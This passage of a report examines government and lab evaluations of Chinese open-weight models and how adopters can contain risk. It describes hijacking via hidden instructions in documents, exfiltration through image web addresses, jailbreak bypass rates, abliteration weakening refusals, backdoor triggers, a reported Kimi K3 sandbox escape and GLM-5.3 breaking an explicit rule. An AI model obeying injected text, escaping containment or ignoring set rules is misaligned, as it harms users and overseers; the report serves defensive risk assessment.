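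NIST concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. An adopter that runs the model as an agent has already given it some access, so anyone who hijacks it could use this ability. But the assessment did not measure how easily Kimi K3 can be hijacked, which the adopter would need to know to estimate the risk.

CAISI's next report, on 17 September, covered GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities. The Straits Times reports that NIST described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks so far, and put it around four months behind leading American systems.

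| Model | CAISI's results came out | Main results cover |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | Performance, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, political narratives, adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | Censorship, among other subjects |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | Capability in five fields |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Overall and cyber capability, safeguards, hijacking, jailbreaks |
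| Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026 | Cyber capability and safeguards |
| GLM-5.3 | 17 September 2026 | Cyber capability |

None of the 2026 reports includes cost or political narratives among its main findings. Hijacking and jailbreaks reappear in the main findings for GLM-5.2, but not after that. CAISI may have had good reason to publish a short report quickly on a model that could help attackers, but adopters now have the least information about faults in the newest models.

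### Other tests of GLM-5.3

Several organisations tested GLM-5.3 for much the same thing. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Zhipu would hold back the model's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because Zhipu itself considered the model so good at exploiting security flaws.

Anthropic judged GLM-5.3's safeguards to be weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) adds that GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic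 had released only to selected users. The difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic sells closed models and gains if customers distrust open ones, but CAISI and Irregular also found GLM-5.3 to be more capable at cyberattacks than any other open-weight model they had tested.

Anthropic's staff also made an altered copy of GLM-5.3 by "abliteration", a way of weakening a model's refusals by editing its weights. According to Kumari, the copy still performed most normal tasks. An insurer that tested such a copy only on insurance claims might therefore not notice that its refusals had been weakened.

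On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that this ability was more than twice the previous model's. Confirmation from a second government is valuable, but adopters would have learned more if one of the evaluators had tested for hijacking or invented facts instead.

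Adopters cannot simply combine figures from these reports. In the joint assessment in July, the leading models ran their own code in about half of the ExploitBench tasks, whereas Anthropic reported complete attacks in 14% of Mythos Preview's attempts. The set-ups differed, and the models and definitions may have differed too. Adopters should compare models only within the same report.

### How far open models trail closed ones

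Evaluators often express the difference between open and closed models as the number of months between an open model's release and the release of the best closed models that first matched its score. In the Kimi K3 assessment, NIST combined results from many tasks on a scale where 400 extra points make the odds of solving a task ten times as high. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points above it has odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance.

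UK AISI based its estimate on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On the networks it only matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. The institute considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it did not adjust its set-up to get their best performance.

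Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives an estimate from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines results into an index of cyber capability and also has an index of general capability. The table shows the main estimates. Where a source names only the matching closed model, the count starts from that model's release.

| Source | Open model | What the test measured | Months behind |
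|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General capability | About 8 |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 |
| NIST | GLM-5.2 | General capability | About 6 |
| NIST | GLM-5.2 | Cyber capability | About 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 |
| The Straits Times, citing NIST | GLM-5.3 | Cyber capability | About 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 |
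| Epoch AI | Leading open models since January 2026 | General capability | 4 on average |

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing estimates for different models. The British range is for GLM-5.2, and its lower end agrees with NIST, which also matched that model's cyber capability to Opus 4.6. NIST and Epoch AI still differ by two or three months on GLM-5.3. They use different tests, and developers release only a few leading models a year, so a small difference in scores can change which closed model counts as the match. NIST also found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall, while Epoch AI's averages suggest the opposite for open models in general.

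The gap between open and closed models seems to have narrowed. UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released from January to September 2025. In July 2026 it warned that its new figure could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 repeated that jump in August on at least one benchmark.

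For an adopter, a gap in months is mainly a rough guide to which models are worth testing. If the insurer already knows that GPT-5.2 summarises its claims well, NIST's finding that GLM-5.2 has similar overall capabilities is a good reason to try the open model. The insurer may not need a model near the frontier, because one from a year ago might already have been good enough.

The insurer can also use the cyber figure to estimate how soon criminals may have today's best hacking abilities without a vendor's safeguards. In an Anthropic test that Kumari describes, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack for $20.40, using eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention. The insurer should therefore install browser updates quickly, even if it never adopts an open model. Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught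 the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in.

A gap in months does not measure how often a model invents facts, ignores restrictions or obeys instructions hidden in an invoice. It also does not measure how much worse the open model is, because a four-month gap means a larger difference in capability when closed models are improving fast.

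### Limits of the reports for adopters

The reports arrive shortly after the models. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in 22 days and published its GLM-5.3 results about three weeks after the weights were due. Many companies take longer than that to approve any new software, so an insurer could usually wait for the report.

The reports' narrow coverage is a much bigger problem. DoorDash alone had approved 25 families of Chinese models, while CAISI's reports cover three developers. None is about Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb uses, and none is mainly about an American open-weight model or the small models that account for most downloads. An adopter that chooses Llama has no reason to assume Llama would have done better than DeepSeek in CAISI's tests.

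CAISI's set-up also differs from an adopter's. In the Kimi K3 assessment, CAISI turned off the system-level safeguards of the closed American models to measure their full capabilities. A company that buys one of those models gets a version that refuses more requests. An adopter that compresses or fine-tunes an open model may also weaken safeguards that CAISI found intact.

The reports mainly cover questions that matter to national security officials. A hospital wants to know whether a model will invent a dose when it summarises a patient's notes, and an insurer whether it will leave out an injury, but the published findings cover neither. None of the main findings comes from a search for backdoors, even though CAISI's mandate includes hidden malicious behaviour.

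Because of these limits, a bad result is more useful to an adopter than a good one. If a model follows most of the malicious instructions in CAISI's simulation, the insurer can move on to another candidate unless it has a strong reason to expect better results in its own office. Even if the model resists them, the insurer still has to test its own compressed copy with its own documents and prompts.

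CAISI could make its reports more useful with little extra work, since it already has the model running. It could add the same short set of tests to every report, covering hijacking, jailbreaks, refusals of harmless requests, invented facts in summaries and obedience to restrictions. It could publish the rate for each test with the number of attempts, and run the same tests on two or three other open-weight models, including an American one. An insurer could then compare GLM-5.3 with gpt-oss in a few minutes.

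### Leadership and publication disputes in 2026

Whether CAISI will publish such reports depends partly on its future. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026), CAISI lost a new director in April within days of the hire. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

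On 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about CAISI. Khanna cited public reports that the White House had ousted two of its leaders, Collin Burns and Chris Falls, that CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies, and that it had been blocked from publishing model assessments. He asked Lutnick to explain each action, and the committee's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) lists his questions. AP, however, reported that the second director resigned, though officials sometimes resign because they are about to be dismissed.

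Khanna also objected that CAISI had stopped publishing results on content manipulation, such as propaganda and censorship, in its latest evaluations of Chinese models. The Kimi K3 assessment, for example, covers only cyber capabilities. The letter does not establish whether CAISI stopped running these tests or ran them without publishing the results.

Khanna also asked about security experts' concerns that Kimi K3 had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, during a third party's performance tests. The joint assessment, from three weeks earlier, has no result on this. A company that wanted to run Kimi K3 as an agent would need to know how any escape happened and whether an ordinary sandbox would have stopped it.

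Khanna asked for answers by 1 September. No public reply is known as of December 2026.

AP reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which is too broad if it means all of it. CAISI released the GLM-5.3 assessment a month after Khanna's letter. On 16 October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published practices for handling incidents with AI agents, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. These are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. AP's claim fits evaluations of named models better, because none is known to have appeared since the GLM-5.3 report. Officials may have blocked some reports and allowed others, but nobody has publicly identified the blocked ones.

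Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the administration could change or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. An adopter can't settle this from outside, but it can give more weight to results that other evaluators have reproduced. They have reproduced CAISI's finding on GLM-5.3's cyber capability, but not its hijacking result for GLM-5.2.

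Open-weight models also appear to fall outside the main federal safety review. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, but it reportedly does not cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web. CAISI can still evaluate open models, because it doesn't need a developer's permission to test weights that anyone can download. But once thousands of organisations have copies, a review can only warn them about a flaw that an earlier review could have led the developer to fix before release.

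Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked in the AP story what role government testing plays if the largest AI companies also set up their own evaluations or hire outside firms. For open models, it has a fairly clear role in providing tests that others may not pay for. A vendor of a closed model can pay an outside firm to test it and use the results to win customers. A developer that gives its weights away earns little from each adopter, so it has less reason to pay, and each adopter would rather someone else did.

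Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved a bill in June to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. The bill is not known to have become law.

By mid-October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still covers backdoors in adversaries' systems. It also includes developing guidelines with the rest of NIST, so it would allow a guide for adopters.

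In December 2026, an adopter considering a model released since September will probably find no American government test results for it. The adopter can't infer anything from this, because CAISI may not have tested the model or may have tested it without publishing the results. The British institute has said it will continue to evaluate leading open-weight models, and the Japanese institute has begun to publish, so both are worth checking. Their recent reports, like CAISI's, are about cyberattacks, so the adopter will still have to run most other tests itself.

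## Limiting the harm from what the checks miss

An insurer that has finished its checks still cannot rule out a rare error, a backdoor or a successful hijacking. It can limit the damage by controlling what information the model receives, what the model can do and how staff use its answers.

### What guardrails cannot guarantee

Many adopters start with guardrails, the rules and filters meant to block unacceptable requests and answers. In June 2026, NIST announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, which is text written to make an AI system break its rules. The proof is in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), a paper by a senior NIST scientist.

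Vassilev adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that a fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev treats a guardrail as a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The statement "every program that outputs this prompt is more than n bits long" must be true of some forbidden prompts, because there are infinitely many of them (anyone can lengthen one with harmless words) but only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer.

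Suppose the checker could verify this statement for some forbidden prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found such a case, and output the prompt. It would need about log₂ n bits to store the number n and a fixed number of bits for the search, so for a large n the whole program would be shorter than n bits. But it would output a prompt that no program of that length can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement.

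The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, though, not whether a prompt is harmful. A filter can block a prompt without proving anything about it. A filter that blocked every prompt would stop all attacks but make the model unusable. The proof alone therefore doesn't show that every guardrail lets some attack through. CAISI's hijacking contest is better evidence for NIST's practical conclusion, since the participants hijacked all 13 models.

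Vassilev also gives a more ordinary reason to expect failures, the ambiguity of language. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could be a question about history, a student's question about cryptography or a request for help with a crime, and a filter cannot tell which from the wording alone.

In a written statement to a House hearing, the Google security executive Hansen (2025) suggested adapting defences against older attacks such as SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection almost completely by marking user input as data, which the database never runs. Language models have no equally firm boundary, because they process their instructions and the insurer's documents as one stream of text. Cleaning the input still helps. Removing invisible text from invoices, for example, would defeat an instruction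 in tiny white type but not one in an ordinary sentence.

NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the impact of a successful attack and recover quickly. Some of the best ways to limit the impact don't depend on interpreting language. A model running on a machine with no outside connection cannot send a file to a stranger, however cleverly the stranger words the request. Vassilev also counts access rights, approval procedures and logs as guardrails, but the proof is about prompts and doesn't show that these other controls fail.

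### What each measure stops

| Measure | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| No outside network connection | Malware that downloads more code; an agent that sends records to a stranger | Wrong answers; data in an output that someone later opens or forwards |
| Fewest permissions | Use of files, payments and systems that the task doesn't require | Harm within the access that the agent has |
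| Automatic checks on outputs | Impossible amounts, wrong formats, known kinds of insecure code | Plausible mistakes |
| Human approval | Payments, deletions and messages that look wrong | Subtle mistakes, and whatever a tired person approves |
| Logs and alerts | Further harm, once someone notices a problem | The first incident; rare failures that look normal |
| A reserve model | Continued use of a faulty model | Harm before the switch; faults that both models share |

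An adopter that hosts an open-weight model can cut it off from the internet completely, because the model needs no connection once its files are in place. A coding agent often needs to download software packages, but the adopter can provide them from an internal store of approved copies.

Data can also leave through a person's browser. A hijacked model could put a claimant's diagnosis into the web address of an image and include the image in its summary. When a claims handler opens the summary, the browser requests the image, which sends the diagnosis to the attacker's server. Displaying summaries as plain text prevents this.

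A model that only summarises files needs no permissions, because the insurer's own software can fetch each file, pass the text to the model and store the answer. An agent should have its own account, with access only to the files for its current task, rather than use an employee's login. The insurer must enforce these limits outside the model, because a model may not follow the instructions in its prompt. GLM-5.3, for example, repeatedly broke an explicit rule in Irregular's tests.

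An attacker can steal data by hijacking an agent only if the agent reads text from outsiders, can see private data and can send it out. The insurer can prevent the theft by removing any one of these abilities. For instance, an agent that reads strangers' emails could work without access to claim files.

Treating outputs as untrusted means handling them as the insurer would handle a form from an unknown sender. Ordinary software can check that a claim number exists and that a proposed payment is within the policy's limit, but it can't tell whether a driver really braked before the collision. It can also run generated code in an isolated environment and scan it for common flaws.

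Human approval works best for rare actions that are difficult or impossible to undo. An employee who has to approve 500 actions a day, at one minute each, would need more than eight hours and would soon stop reading them. For payments, the approval screen should take the amount and account number from the payment system, because a hijacked agent could describe the payment falsely.

Wrong advice is the hardest fault to contain because it can get past access limits, format checks and human approval. For example, a model's summary of an insurance policy might list flood damage as excluded when the exclusion covers only rising groundwater. A claims handler who believes the summary would then reject a valid claim.

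The insurer can make such mistakes easier to notice by requiring a page reference for every fact that affects payment, although this doesn't help with facts the model leaves out. It can also give staff practice files with planted errors and count how many they find. If they find 12 out of 40, the insurer shouldn't assume that human review will catch most of the model's mistakes.

Logs should record the model's hash, the prompt, the documents, the answer, every action and who approved it. The agent must not be able to change them. Hansen recommends monitoring the inputs and outputs of AI systems for misuse, and the insurer can use the same records to detect faults, such as a sudden rise in refused summaries. A backdoor that appears in one claim in a million is too rare to noticeably change any average, but once someone discovers the trigger, the insurer can search its logs and find the affected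 customers. Because the logs contain medical details, they need as much protection as the claim files.

### DoorDash's safeguards

ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection into a Governance Test* explains how DoorDash came to describe its safeguards to Congress. On 6 July 2026, DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang wrote that the company's AI code reviewer sends simpler work to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, and harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5. DoorDash said that in its own tests this pair did better and cost less than the two Claude models it was then using.

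On 31 July, the two House committees asked DoorDash for information. According to ComplexDiscovery, they wanted to know how the company tested for altered files, unusual behaviour, insecure code and disclosure of data, and how it would replace a model. In the letter, quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026), the committees accepted that companies have practical reasons to use Chinese models, but said these do not remove "the need for risk-based safeguards".

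Uren quotes DoorDash as saying that it treats the model's inputs as untrusted, in addition to checking files and distrusting outputs. Distrusting inputs is important for a delivery company because any customer or restaurant can write text that a model later processes. DoorDash's guardrails also overlap, so the failure of one need not cause harm.

Using a model to review code carries less risk than letting it write code. If Kimi K2.6 misses a flaw, the code is no worse than before, unless programmers review it less carefully because they expect the model to find mistakes. A task's difficulty is a poor guide to its risk. A one-line change to a login page may be easy to review and still expose every customer's account, so an adopter that divides work between models should consider how much harm a mistake could do as well as how difficult each task is.

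The description of these safeguards comes from DoorDash itself, and the published accounts don't show how often its guardrails stopped anything. *DoorDash says AI tools used to steal user data* (Greig, 2026) reported in December 2026 that hackers had taken customers' names, phone numbers and addresses the month before. DoorDash did not say which AI tools the hackers used. Nobody has publicly connected the theft to the open models that DoorDash runs, so it isn't evidence that these safeguards failed.

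### A tested way to switch models

Replacing a model within a larger system can take months, as it could at DoorDash. An adopter that finds a serious flaw therefore needs a way to work safely in the meantime, such as turning off the model's tools or giving the riskiest tasks back to staff.

An adopter may also have to switch models for political or legal reasons. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. It adds that a federal order made public in October bans DeepSeek from federal civilian systems, and that the committees want to ban all Chinese models from work on federal contracts. An insurer with a federal contract might then have to replace a model that works well. The joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner also says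 that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

A reserve model is useful only if the insurer has tested it with its own software and prompts. The insurer could run the reserve on 50 recent claims every three months and use it for one day of real work a year. The reserve should also come from a different model family. Rakuten AI 3.0 would be a poor reserve for DeepSeek V3 because it probably has many of the same faults.

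### NIST's control overlays

Most of these measures are standard in computer security, and NIST lists them in Special Publication 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls. The catalogue includes least privilege (control AC-6), network boundaries (SC-7), event logging (AU-2) and contingency plans (CP-2). NIST also develops overlays, which select controls from the catalogue and adapt them to one kind of system.

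NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026) describes a project to write overlays for five uses of AI: assistants based on language models, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS in October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The overlays for assistants and single agents would be the most useful to adopters of open language models.

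NIST has not finished any of the five. As of early December 2026, the project page has a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. The outline covers predictive AI, such as systems that estimate how likely a claim is to be fraudulent. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* reports that NIST has also asked for information on how to measure and improve the security of agents, to prepare for more detailed guidance.

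An adopter's security team can start with the general catalogue, but it must work out for itself how each control applies to a model. The overlays aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. That aim covers stolen records and altered weights well, but it less clearly covers a model that misreads a policy, so NIST should add ways to check the model's advice before staff act on it. NIST should also say which controls an adopter must take over when it has no vendor.

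### Flaws found after adoption

When an open-weight developer fixes a flaw, each adopter has to hear about the new version, repeat its tests and install it. A small developer may never publish a fix. Attackers can also test attacks on their own copy of the weights until one works, with no vendor to notice the failed attempts.

The insurer therefore needs a plan of its own. Someone should follow news about each model and the models it came from, and someone must have the authority to turn off an agent at night. When a serious report arrives, the insurer should restrict the model before investigating. It could remove an agent's email access within an hour, search the logs for earlier cases, and then choose among a filter, more training, a new version and the reserve model. A filter for a known trigger is quick to install but may miss similar phrases that have the same effect.

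Vassilev told NIST that when hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits it soon afterwards in other systems that have the same weakness. Thousands of organisations can use the same model weights, but one that finds a flaw has no reliable way to warn the others. A notice on the model's Hugging Face page may not reach organisations that downloaded the model last year or use a renamed copy.

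For ordinary software, the CVE programme gives each publicly known flaw a number, and NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds details such as its severity. A similar system for models would have to identify the affected weights by their hashes and list known models derived from them, so that a company using a fine-tuned copy could find the warning.

Reports would also need more than a single bad answer, because a model's answers vary. Someone who reports insecure code should give the prompts, the settings, the number of failures and attempts, and the results for similar prompts without the suspected cause. The channel should accept ordinary errors as well as flaws that help attackers. It should record flaws, which are properties of the model, separately from incidents, which are harms that have occurred. Adopters can then judge from the number of incidents how urgent a flaw is. The insurer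 would have to reproduce the problem with invented claims to avoid sending in customers' records.

Someone would then have to confirm the reports. CAISI has the skills, but with $10 million a year it could not reproduce every reported problem, so it would have to start with those that involve popular models and serious harm.

Deciding when to publish a flaw is harder for open-weight models than for ordinary software. People who find a software flaw usually give the vendor time to fix it first. An open-weight model may have no fix coming, so adopters should get the list of affected versions and a temporary restriction at once. Adopters need a backdoor's trigger to search their logs, but publishing it would help attackers. If the trigger is a rare fixed phrase, the channel could publish its hash instead. Adopters could hash the phrases in their logs and look for a match, while attackers would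 find it very hard to recover the phrase from the hash. This would not protect a trigger made of common words, which attackers could guess.

### A worked example with one model and two uses

This example and all its numbers are invented. An insurer is considering an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters for two jobs. One is summarising internal documents, such as meeting notes and office procedures, without access to any tools. The other is working as a coding agent with access to the company's code repositories.

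The insurer wants 95% confidence that serious mistakes will cost no more than $5,000 a month in either job. If n tests produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Let N be the number of tasks a month, c the average cost of a serious failure that nobody catches, and d the share of failures that people or software catch in time. The upper bound on the monthly loss is then N × (3/n) × (1 − d) × c. To keep it within a limit L, the insurer needs

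n ≥ 3 × N × (1 − d) × c / L

failure-free tests. Checking a summary takes 20 minutes, and checking code for security flaws takes two hours.

| Use | Tasks a month | Cost per missed failure | Share caught | Tests needed | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, no tools | 20,000 | $50 | 50% | 300 | 100 hours |
| Coding agent, all repositories, no review | 400 | $20,000 | 0% | 4,800 | 9,600 hours |
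| Coding agent, all repositories, with review | 400 | $20,000 | 80% | 960 | 1,920 hours |
| Coding agent, internal tools only, with review | 150 | $5,000 | 80% | 90 | 180 hours |

If the agent could change any program without review, testing it would take one person about five years. Adding review and limiting the agent to internal tools, such as the program that books meeting rooms, reduces this to about a month. The insurer chooses that option and decides in advance to test 150 tasks instead of 90, so that it can still meet the limit if it finds one flaw.

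| Step | Summaries | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Files and origin (4 hours for both) | Safe format; the hash matches the developer's | Same result |
| Documentation (2 hours for both) | The developer tested long documents | No hijacking results, so the insurer assumes the model is vulnerable |
| Testing | 300 documents, no serious error (100 hours) | 150 tasks, one serious flaw (300 hours); 200 hijacking attempts, 24 successes (40 hours) |
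| Hidden behaviour | No separate scan | A scan finds no fixed trigger (30 hours) |
| Published government tests | None for this model | None for this model |
| Limits on use | No tools or network; plain text with page references | Internal tools only; no customer data or outside network; a programmer approves every change |
| Decision | Approve | Three-month trial |

The summaries need 106 hours of checking, and the coding agent another 370. The insurer wouldn't pay for a backdoor scan for the summaries alone, because a backdoor there could do little more than spoil a summary. It does scan the model for the coding agent, but it doesn't give the agent any extra permissions because of the clean result.

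One flaw in 150 tasks gives an upper bound of about 3.2% on the failure rate, and a possible monthly loss of about $4,700. This is just within the limit, and it assumes that review catches 80% of flaws. The insurer tested that assumption by planting 50 flaws in code, and its programmers and scanning software found 40. With so few planted flaws, the true catch rate could be as low as 70%, which would raise the possible loss to about $7,100. The insurer therefore approves a trial instead of permanent use, and continues to plant flaws to get a better estimate.

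The formula covers accidental failures, so the insurer considers attackers separately. The hijacking attempts succeeded 12% of the time. If each attempt independently has that chance, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The insurer therefore assumes that someone will eventually hijack the agent. If the agent could reach two million customers' records and a leak cost $10 per customer, one attack could cost $20 million, and no amount of ordinary testing would justify that access. Under the restrictions, a hijacked agent can still propose bad code for an internal tool, which a programmer might approve, but it cannot reach customer records or send anything out.

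The insurer also limits its approval for summaries to internal documents, and anyone who wants to use the model for claims has to apply again. If staff used the summaries to decide claims, and a missed error cost $5,000 instead of $50, the insurer would need 30,000 failure-free tests, or 10,000 hours of checking.

In the fourth month, after the insurer has extended the trial, another company reports that the model often writes insecure code when a file mentions a particular payroll program. The insurer turns the agent off within an hour. From its logs, it finds that 11 of the 450 changes so far involved files that mention the program. Two programmers recheck those 11 in three days and repair the one flaw they find. The insurer moves the coding work to the reserve model, while the summaries continue.

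## Who would follow voluntary guidance

The insurer in the worked example spent 476 hours checking one model for two uses. NIST can't make any company do that, because a guide for adopters would be voluntary. But customers, regulators, insurers and courts can all make a company worse off for ignoring NIST's advice.

### How advice becomes an obligation

Contracts are the most direct way to get organisations to follow voluntary guidance. NIST's Special Publication 800-171 lists security measures for organisations outside the government that hold sensitive federal information. NIST cannot enforce it, but the Defense Department writes it into contracts, so a supplier that ignores it breaks its agreement. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), by Congress's audit office, GAO, reports that about 95% of the department's contracts included this requirement in June 2020, excluding contracts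 for off-the-shelf products. An agency could also write a guide on open models into its contracts and require suppliers to provide file hashes and test results for any model in their products. A hospital could ask the same of its software suppliers.

Regulators can also refer to NIST's work. In December 2023, the association of American state insurance regulators adopted a model bulletin saying that insurers should have a written programme for managing AI, including systems they get from others. Insurers may base the programme on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and about half the states have issued the bulletin. Since the framework has little on model weights, a regulator asking an insurer about its copy of an open model such as Qwen would find a more specific guide useful.

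Cyber insurers ask applicants about their security before setting a price, and a wrong answer can be expensive. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel an electronics manufacturer's policy, alleging that the firm had misstated how it used multi-factor authentication, a second check at login. The two sides agreed to cancel it. A question about open models would work in the same way, but nobody has much data on how far checking a model reduces losses, so a discount is hard to calculate. It is simpler to refuse cover, but that gives adopters no reward for careful checks. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

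Auditors need written criteria, which the international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, supplies. A company can get a certificate for meeting that standard, whereas NIST does not certify anyone. In a survey in Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), 36% of organisations named the ISO standard as an influence on their AI practices and 33% named NIST's framework. More organisations (60%) named the EU's data protection law, which carries fines.

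Courts decide after harm occurs whether a company took reasonable care. In a 1932 American case, two tugs lost the barges they were towing in a storm. The crews would have received a weather warning if they had had working radios, and the court held the tugs' owner liable even though few tugs carried radios. A customer harmed by a faulty model could likewise cite a NIST guide as evidence that a check was well known and affordable.

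Following guidance can also help a company defend itself legally. A 2018 Ohio law gives a company sued over a data breach a defence if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework such as NIST's. A Texas law in force since January 2026 protects some companies that discover their own violations and substantially comply with NIST's generative AI profile or a similar document. Lowenstein Sandler's *Preparing for High-Risk AI Uses, California Deadlines, and Federal Interest* (2026) recommends the AI Risk Management Framework to the law firm's clients as a basis for "defensible action". These are good reasons to follow NIST's guidance, but a company could probably satisfy such a law without checking where its model's weights came from, because the documents it has to follow don't cover such checks in any detail.

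### Uptake of earlier guidance

NIST published its voluntary Cybersecurity Framework in February 2014. Two years later, NIST's *Cybersecurity "Rosetta Stone" Celebrates Two Years of Success* cited an estimate by the research company Gartner that 30% of American organisations used it, and a projection of 50% by 2020. Nobody seems to have checked the projection properly. GAO found that by November 2021 the responsible federal agencies had determined adoption in only three of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and had not started in nine. The existing figures cover particular groups, and all but the first come from GAO.

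| Group | Reported use of the framework | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| American organisations, 2016 | 30% | An estimate that doesn't show how fully they used it |
| Small and mid-sized IT businesses, late 2019 | 63 of 100, alone or with other guidance | Keen users may be more likely to answer |
| Cybersecurity experts at energy companies | 71%, most of them alongside an Energy Department model | Some companies had several experts in the poll |
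| Water utilities eligible for a voluntary federal assessment | 146 of 264 | The utilities had to ask for the assessment |

NIST had also counted about 1.6 million downloads of the framework by October 2021, but download counts are a poor measure of use, just as they are for models.

An organisation can say it uses a framework while following very little of it. According to CU Times' *Few Adopt NIST Cybersecurity Framework* (2016), 83% of the organisations that planned to adopt the framework within a year intended to adopt only some of its controls. The figure comes from Tenable, which sells tools for following the framework, but it is plausible. If companies treated a guide on open models the same way, most would probably check the hash, which takes minutes, and skip the hijacking tests.

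Some evidence suggests that the framework helped. All 12 organisations in a 2020 GAO review used it voluntarily and reported benefits, but their reports don't show how many others gave up. Water utilities provide better evidence. The Environmental Protection Agency assessed 146 of them and measured an increase of about 32% in their use of recommended controls. These utilities had volunteered and had help from the agency, so a guide that a company only downloads would probably achieve less.

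Organisations do not always follow guidance, even when it is compulsory. A 2017 executive order required US federal agencies to use the Cybersecurity Framework. A year later, the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security rated 71 of 96 agencies as at risk or at high risk, partly because they had not adopted elements of the framework.

Software bills of materials, the component lists on which AI bills of materials are modelled, spread in a similar way. President Biden promoted them in an executive order in May 2021. In a Linux Foundation survey of 412 organisations that year, 47% already produced or used them and 78% expected to do so in 2022, though organisations tend to adopt such practices more slowly than they plan. Uptake is more certain where a regulator can reject a product for lacking the list. Since October 2023, the Food and Drug Administration has been able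 to turn away applications for new internet-connected medical devices that omit it. Federal purchasing rules have been less reliable. In January 2026 the budget office withdrew its common requirement for software suppliers to attest to secure practices, and left each agency to decide what to ask for. If uptake of a NIST guide relied on federal contracts, a similar policy change could quickly weaken it.

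### The House committees' recommendations

The House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee published a joint report on 20 November 2026. None of its 12 recommendations has become law, but several would affect adopters directly.

According to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the committees want standards for identifying where a model came from, and an AI bill of materials that shows companies and agencies which models their systems contain. Both would help adopters whatever they think of China. Cursor's customers, for example, could have learned from a bill of materials that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model. The standard for identifying origin would have to define when one model counts as derived from another. A fine-tuned copy of Qwen clearly does, but a model trained partly on Qwen's outputs is harder to classify.

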